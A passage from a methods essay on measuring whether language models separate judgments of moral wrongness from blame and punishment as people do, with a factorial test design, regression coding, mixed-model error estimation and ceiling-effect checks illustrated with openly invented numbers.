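| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Leaving children in a hot car for two hours → for two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Shaking a baby, who suffers brain damage → a doll, whose battery dies | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |

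Over all 30 descriptions, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1's ratings moved by 1.18, and those of a version tuned on psychology experiments moved by 1.25. The first two rows of the table change what the person was trying to do, so they do test the effect of intent, which barely changed GPT-4o mini's ratings. The last row changes the victim as well as the injury, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of outcome.

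Overlooking a detail could hide the split completely, because versions of Jenny's story differ by only a few words. A model that overlooked whether her partner let go would show no outcome effect under any question. The interaction between question and outcome would then be zero, even if the model would otherwise have treated blame and wrongness differently. If the model overlooked Jenny's wish to burn her partner, it would judge a failed attempt by the rest of the story.

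The result may not apply to other stories or newer models. Many of the reworded descriptions are bizarre, such as one about a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth, and the models are old. When GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 rated the strawberry farmer, their ratings depended strongly on whether the river flooded. The study also used only ratings of how ethical each act was, so it can't show whether this insensitivity varies with the moral question asked.

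### Habit or meaning

People's answers also depend on wording, as "blame" and "blameworthy" showed, so a model whose answers change with the question isn't necessarily making a mistake. Some answers that seem inconsistent may be compatible. A person can be blameless whether or not they do something, so "no" to both versions of an *Am I the Asshole?* question can be reasonable. Likewise, someone undecided may neither approve nor oppose.

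Huang accepts that yes-or-no answers can't rule out indecision as the reason models tend to answer "no", but gives reasons to doubt that explanation. When models could answer in their own words, they committed to one course of action 97.5% of the time. The tendency also fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", which should not have happened if the models were expressing indecision.

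"How wrong was it?" and "How much should she be punished?" differ in meaning far more than "approve" and "oppose" do. If harm affects a model's answers to the two questions differently, the model may have learned the distinction that people make. An interaction between question and harm would be evidence of this if it stayed the same when the answer words, their order and the direction of the scale changed.

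GPT-4o mini's answers to the footbridge dilemma, in which stopping the trolley means pushing someone into its path, show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. The model answered "yes" 7% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether to push, but 92% of the time when he asked whether pushing was morally permissible. Those answers could be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But on the trolley problem, the same model still answered "yes" when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

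## Separating the effect of the question from the effect of the case

A model with no distorting response habits could still look unlike people if researchers asked it a different question. Suppose a team asks a model how much blame Jenny deserves, and outcome accounts for 22% of the variation in its ratings. The team compares this with a study in which people rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, where outcome accounted for 3%, and concludes that outcome affects the model's judgments far more than people's.

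Both figures come from Cushman, and both describe people. A model that copied human answers perfectly would produce the same gap, because the team changed the respondent and the question at the same time. The gap has two parts:

gap = (model's blame − people's blame) + (people's blame − people's wrongness)

Each term is an outcome effect. The first bracket is the difference between the model and people, which the team wanted to measure. The second is the difference between people's judgments of blame and wrongness, and in this example it accounts for the whole gap. The two brackets can also cancel. A model that gives outcomes too little weight when assigning blame could match the human figures for wrongness, and the team would call it human-like.

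This mistake is easy to make with published results, because studies of models use such different questions. Almeida and colleagues asked for ratings of blame and punishment, while Wu and Dreher asked about moral character. *Sparks of Rationality* measured punishment by agreement with the statement "Recommended punishment should be severe." A model could disagree with that statement whether it recommended a small fine or no penalty, so this measure might not detect the effect of an outcome that raised the penalty from nothing to a fine.

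### Building the test

A study can separate the effect of the question from the effect of the case by asking models and people every question about every version of every story. The stories would follow Cushman's design, and the five questions would cover wrongness, permissibility, punishment, "blame" and "blameworthy", with the last two treated as separate questions.

The test could use 40 settings: Cushman's original eight and 32 new ones. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises against giving models well-known test items word for word, and suggests that a model may be recalling text if it responds differently to equivalent items in new words. Comparing the two sets would show whether a model produces the split only in the settings it may have read about.

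Each question also needs several wordings. If researchers use only one, they cannot tell the effect of asking about punishment from the effect of that particular sentence. The wordings must all ask for the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants to keep the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning constant. "How wrong was Jenny's behavior?" and "How wrong was what Jenny did?" would qualify. If some wordings name the act, as Kneer and Machery's did, the proportion that name it should be the same for every question.

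Half the prompts would reverse the 1-to-7 scale, making 1 the harshest answer, and researchers would convert those answers by subtracting them from 8. Suppose a model would rate an act 5, but a bias toward high numbers adds half a point. On the normal scale, it answers 5.5. On the reversed scale, it answers 3.5 instead of 3, which converts to 4.5. The two ratings average 5, so the bias cancels out.

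Each prompt would start a fresh conversation and contain one ending and one question. Researchers should send the prompts in random order, so that a change in the model during the study affects all the questions alike. In a separate arm, they would show the model both endings before asking for ratings, to see whether it then treats lucky and unlucky agents the same, as most people do.

Researchers should report how many answers are refusals or unusable for each question and ending, and decide beforehand how to treat odd answers. In the flood experiments, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes answered a seven-point question with a number between 10 and 70, and Almeida and colleagues converted these answers back to the seven-point scale. To see how much refusals could matter, researchers can fill in the missing ratings twice, first with the values that would shrink the interaction most and then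 with those that would enlarge it most.

Researchers should also ask the model how likely the harm was and how negligent the agent was, since it may infer facts that the story leaves out. Lin describes research by Gui and Toubia, who found that a model told a product costs $8 instead of $5 may assume that competitors' prices have also changed. Similarly, a model that reads about a burned hand may assume that Jenny was working carelessly. These questions should also be asked in separate conversations. Researchers could then check whether outcomes affect moral ratings most in the stories where they also raise perceived negligence.

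Finally, people must judge the same stories, with the same wordings and scales. Lin warns that the scores would still not be directly comparable, because the same level of condemnation might correspond to a 5 from people and a 6 from a model.

With 40 settings, eight versions of each, five questions, four wordings and two scale directions, there would be 12,800 prompts, far fewer than the 1.35 million Huang sent. Collecting human ratings would be harder. Getting 20 ratings for each version under each question, spread over the wordings, would take 32,000 ratings. If each person judged eight stories, that would require 4,000 people, compared with 1,120 in Cushman's first three experiments.

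Model answers cost little, so researchers can easily keep changing the prompt until they get the result they want. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues on using models to label research data. Depending on the model and prompt, 31% of the hypotheses they tested led to incorrect conclusions, and someone choosing the settings dishonestly could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects. Researchers should therefore publish the wordings and the planned analysis before collecting any answers.

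### The regression

Suppose the test produces these average ratings for wrongness and punishment. All the numbers are invented.

| | Wrongness, harm | Wrongness, no harm | Punishment, harm | Punishment, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm intended** | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| **Harm not intended** | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

When the agent intends harm, the outcome effect is 1.2 points for punishment and 0.2 for wrongness, so the question-by-outcome interaction is 1.0. When the agent does not intend harm, the outcome effect is 0.8 for punishment and 0.5 for wrongness, so the interaction is 0.3.

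A regression estimates all these differences together. Let Q be 0 for wrongness and 1 for punishment, let I be 1 if the agent expected and wanted harm and 0 if the agent did neither, and let O be 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Then:

rating = b₀ + b₁Q + b₂I + b₃O + b₄QI + b₅QO + b₆IO + b₇QIO + scenario + wording + error

The scenario and wording terms account for differences between stories and between sentences. Each product equals 1 only when all the variables in it equal 1, so QO applies only to punishment ratings of harmful endings. The table gives each coefficient's value in the example.

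| Coefficient | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Wrongness of a benign act | 1.3 |
| b₁ (question) | Punishment minus wrongness for a benign act | −0.1 |
| b₂ (intent) | What intent adds to wrongness when no harm occurs | 5.2 |
| b₃ (outcome) | What harm adds to wrongness when nobody intended it | 0.5 |
| b₄ (question by intent) | What intent adds to punishment, minus what it adds to wrongness, when no harm occurs | −1.6 |
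| b₅ (question by outcome) | The interaction for unintended harm | 0.3 |
| b₆ (intent by outcome) | How much the outcome effect on wrongness changes when the agent intends harm | −0.3 |
| b₇ (all three) | How much the question-by-outcome interaction changes when the agent intends harm | 0.7 |

The split appears in b₅ and b₇. The interaction is 0.3 for unintended harm (b₅) and 1.0 for intended harm (b₅ + b₇). The negative b₄ shows the other half of Cushman's pattern, in which intent matters less to punishment than to wrongness. Intent adds 5.2 points to the wrongness of a harmless act here but only 3.6 to the punishment.

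With each factor coded as 0 and 1, b₅ covers only unintended harm, so treating it as the size of the split in general would understate the split. Coding each factor as −½ and +½ instead makes the same coefficient the average of the two interactions, 0.65. A question-by-outcome coefficient is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't report its coding.

In the full test, separate terms for belief and desire would replace I. To compare a model with people, researchers would add a term for the kind of respondent and multiply it by the others. The interaction between respondent, question and outcome would show whether the question changes the effect of outcome more for the model or for people. In the opening example, that interaction would be zero if the model gave the same answers as people to both questions.

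### Why repeated answers add little

Asking a model one question about one story 1,000 times still tests only one story. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against treating 1,000 such answers as 1,000 independent participants, because the margin of error would be far too small. Repetition gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but no information about how it would answer the same question about another story.

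Huang's results show that repeating a prompt can add little information. Even at a temperature of 1, 40% of the repeated rating prompts produced the same answer every time. In a typical model configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for about a tenth of the variation between different forms of the same question. Huang therefore based the margins of error on the number of dilemmas, at most 18 per comparison, not the number of requests.

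Researchers should treat both stories and wordings as samples from the many they could have written. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the American standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the test represents. A claim that a model shows the split is usually about the wider set, so its margin of error has to include the uncertainty that comes from which stories the researchers happened to write.

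A mixed model, a regression that treats some factors as random samples, can include this uncertainty. It must let the interaction vary from story to story and the outcome effect vary between wordings of the same question. Only letting some stories receive harsher ratings than others isn't enough, because that difference cancels out of the interaction. Without the additional variation in the model, a peculiarity of a few stories may be mistaken for an effect of the question. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the same error in studies that judge a prompt by a single answer, where random variation between answers can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

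A simplified version of Messing's formula shows where extra answers help:

variance of the estimated interaction = story variance ÷ S + wording variance ÷ W + repeat variance ÷ (S × W × R)

S is the number of stories, W is the number of wordings for each question, and R is the number of repeats. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.8 between stories, 0.3 between wordings and 1.0 between repeats. These numbers are also invented.

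| Design | Stories | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many repeats | 8 | 1 | 100 | 0.41 |
| Many stories | 40 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |

Both designs produce 800 estimates of the interaction, but the second halves the standard error. In the first design, someone who treated the 800 estimates as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.05. An interaction of 0.3 would then seem to be more than six standard errors from zero, when it is less than one. Even the second design would leave the interaction of 0.3 for unintended harm uncertain, at one and a half standard errors from zero, though it would easily detect the interaction of 1.0 for intended harm.

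Real studies contain smaller errors of this kind. In two applications, one on the safety of models' answers and one on political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety data, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation, while the choice of model to judge the answers accounted for 43.8%. Given Huang's findings, wording probably matters more when a model makes moral judgments, but a small pilot study would show whether to add more stories or more wordings.

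The models tested are also a sample, and usually a tiny one. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. A team that tested four could say that each showed the split, but could not estimate how common the split is among language models.

### The top of the scale

The interaction of 1.0 for intended harm may be an overestimate. When the intended harm doesn't occur, the average wrongness rating is already 6.5 out of 7, so harm can raise it by at most half a point. The average punishment rating is 4.8, so harm can raise it by up to 2.2 points. Harm could therefore appear to matter more to punishment because wrongness ratings can't rise much further, which psychologists call a ceiling effect.

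Suppose that 80% of the wrongness ratings for the failed attempt are 7, the top of the scale, 10% are 5 and 10% are 4, for an average of 6.5. Suppose also that harm makes every judgment one point harsher. The 5s become 6s and the 4s become 5s, but the 7s cannot rise, so the average reaches only 6.7 and the one-point effect is measured as 0.2. If harm raises punishment ratings by 1.2 points and none of them have hit the ceiling, the measured interaction is 1.2 − 0.2, or 1.0. The true interaction is 1.2 − 1.0, or 0.2, and the ceiling produced the other 0.8.

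The bottom of the scale has less effect in this example. Ratings of unintended, harmless acts average 1.3 for wrongness and 1.2 for punishment, so a floor would limit ratings on both questions about equally and, if anything, hide slightly more of the effect on punishment. The floor is therefore unlikely to have created the interaction of 0.3. Cushman's ratings for accidental harm were far from the top of the scale, so they are useful evidence that the human split is more than a ceiling effect.

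False interactions of this kind are a known problem in psychology. Domingue and colleagues (2022) show that when a scale cuts off extreme values, ordinary linear regression can find interactions that do not exist. For example, *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys experiments on whether a harder first target worsens the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Scores for the easy and hard versions converged near 100% in every experiment that found such an effect, but not in those that found none.

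Researchers should look first at the individual ratings. If 80% of the answers about a failed attempt are 7s, the highest rating, most of the effect that harm might have had won't show up in the average. But counting the 7s may not be enough to establish whether the limit of the scale hid an effect. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes a dispute over an experiment by Schnall, in which people who had read words about cleanliness judged moral offences less harshly. A replication found no difference, and Schnall objected that too many people had chosen the highest rating for a difference to appear. Other researchers analysed the same ratings in different ways, and at least one team concluded that these high ratings could not explain the failure to replicate.

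A better check is to write stories that keep ratings away from the top of the scale. Researchers could do this by weakening the intent, for instance by having Jenny think that a burn is only possible. Making the injury milder would also lower ratings, but it would shrink the outcome effect. If wrongness then averaged about 4 without harm and rose by a full point with it, the original increase was only 0.2 mostly because of the ceiling. If wrongness still rose by only 0.2 while punishment rose by more than a point, the outcome would really affect punishment more than wrongness.

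Ordinal regression also helps. It assumes that a continuous judgment lies behind each rating and that six cut-points divide it into the seven possible answers. A 7 means any judgment above the highest cut-point, and the distance from 6 to 7 need not equal the distance from 3 to 4. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend this method because there is no sure way to detect the distortion with ordinary averages. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), who provide a tutorial, note that treating ratings as exact quantities can even reverse the apparent order of two groups. But ordinal regression cannot recover much information if nearly every answer is a 7, because those answers do not show how far above the cut-point each judgment lies.

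A scale can also mislead when ratings don't reach its limits. In the example, both questions put the four cases in the same order, with intentional harm worst, then attempted harm, accidental harm and the benign act. A model's ratings on both questions could come from a single judgment of each case, converted differently for each question, with wrongness ratings rising steeply at first and then levelling off. That would produce all eight averages even if outcomes had the same weight under both questions. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* explains, following Loftus, that stretching or compressing a scale can remove this kind of interaction, and checks its own results by repeating the analysis on several versions of the scale.

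Stretching the rating scale cannot make two questions rank a pair of cases in opposite orders. Suppose a driver glances at a phone and kills a child, while Jenny tries to burn her partner's hand and fails. If a model consistently rated Jenny's act as more wrong but gave the driver more punishment, its two answers could not both come from a single verdict. The test should therefore include some deaths as well as minor injuries, so that a bad outcome could outweigh bad intent.

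### What each pattern would mean

The same positive interaction can have several explanations, so researchers need to see where it appears and where it disappears.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Outcome affects punishment more than wrongness in old and new stories, under all wordings and both scale directions, including where ratings are mid-scale | A human-like split, if people show a similar pattern on the same items |
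| Outcome affects every question by about the same amount, and the margin of error rules out all but a tiny interaction | A uniform outcome effect |
| The interaction changes direction or vanishes when the wording, scale direction or answer format changes | A wording artefact |
| The interaction appears only where one question's ratings are close to 1 or 7 | A ceiling or floor effect |
| The interaction appears in Cushman's stories but not in new ones | Memory of published material |

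A nonsignificant interaction does not establish that the outcome effect is uniform. In the eight-story design above, the standard error is 0.41, so a real interaction of half a point would usually be nonsignificant. Researchers should state beforehand the largest interaction they would treat as negligible, and use enough stories to rule out anything larger.

The results for blame will be the hardest to classify. If a model grouped "blame" with punishment and "blameworthy" with wrongness, it might be reproducing a human distinction or responding to the words in a way people don't. Telling which would require people's answers to the same items.
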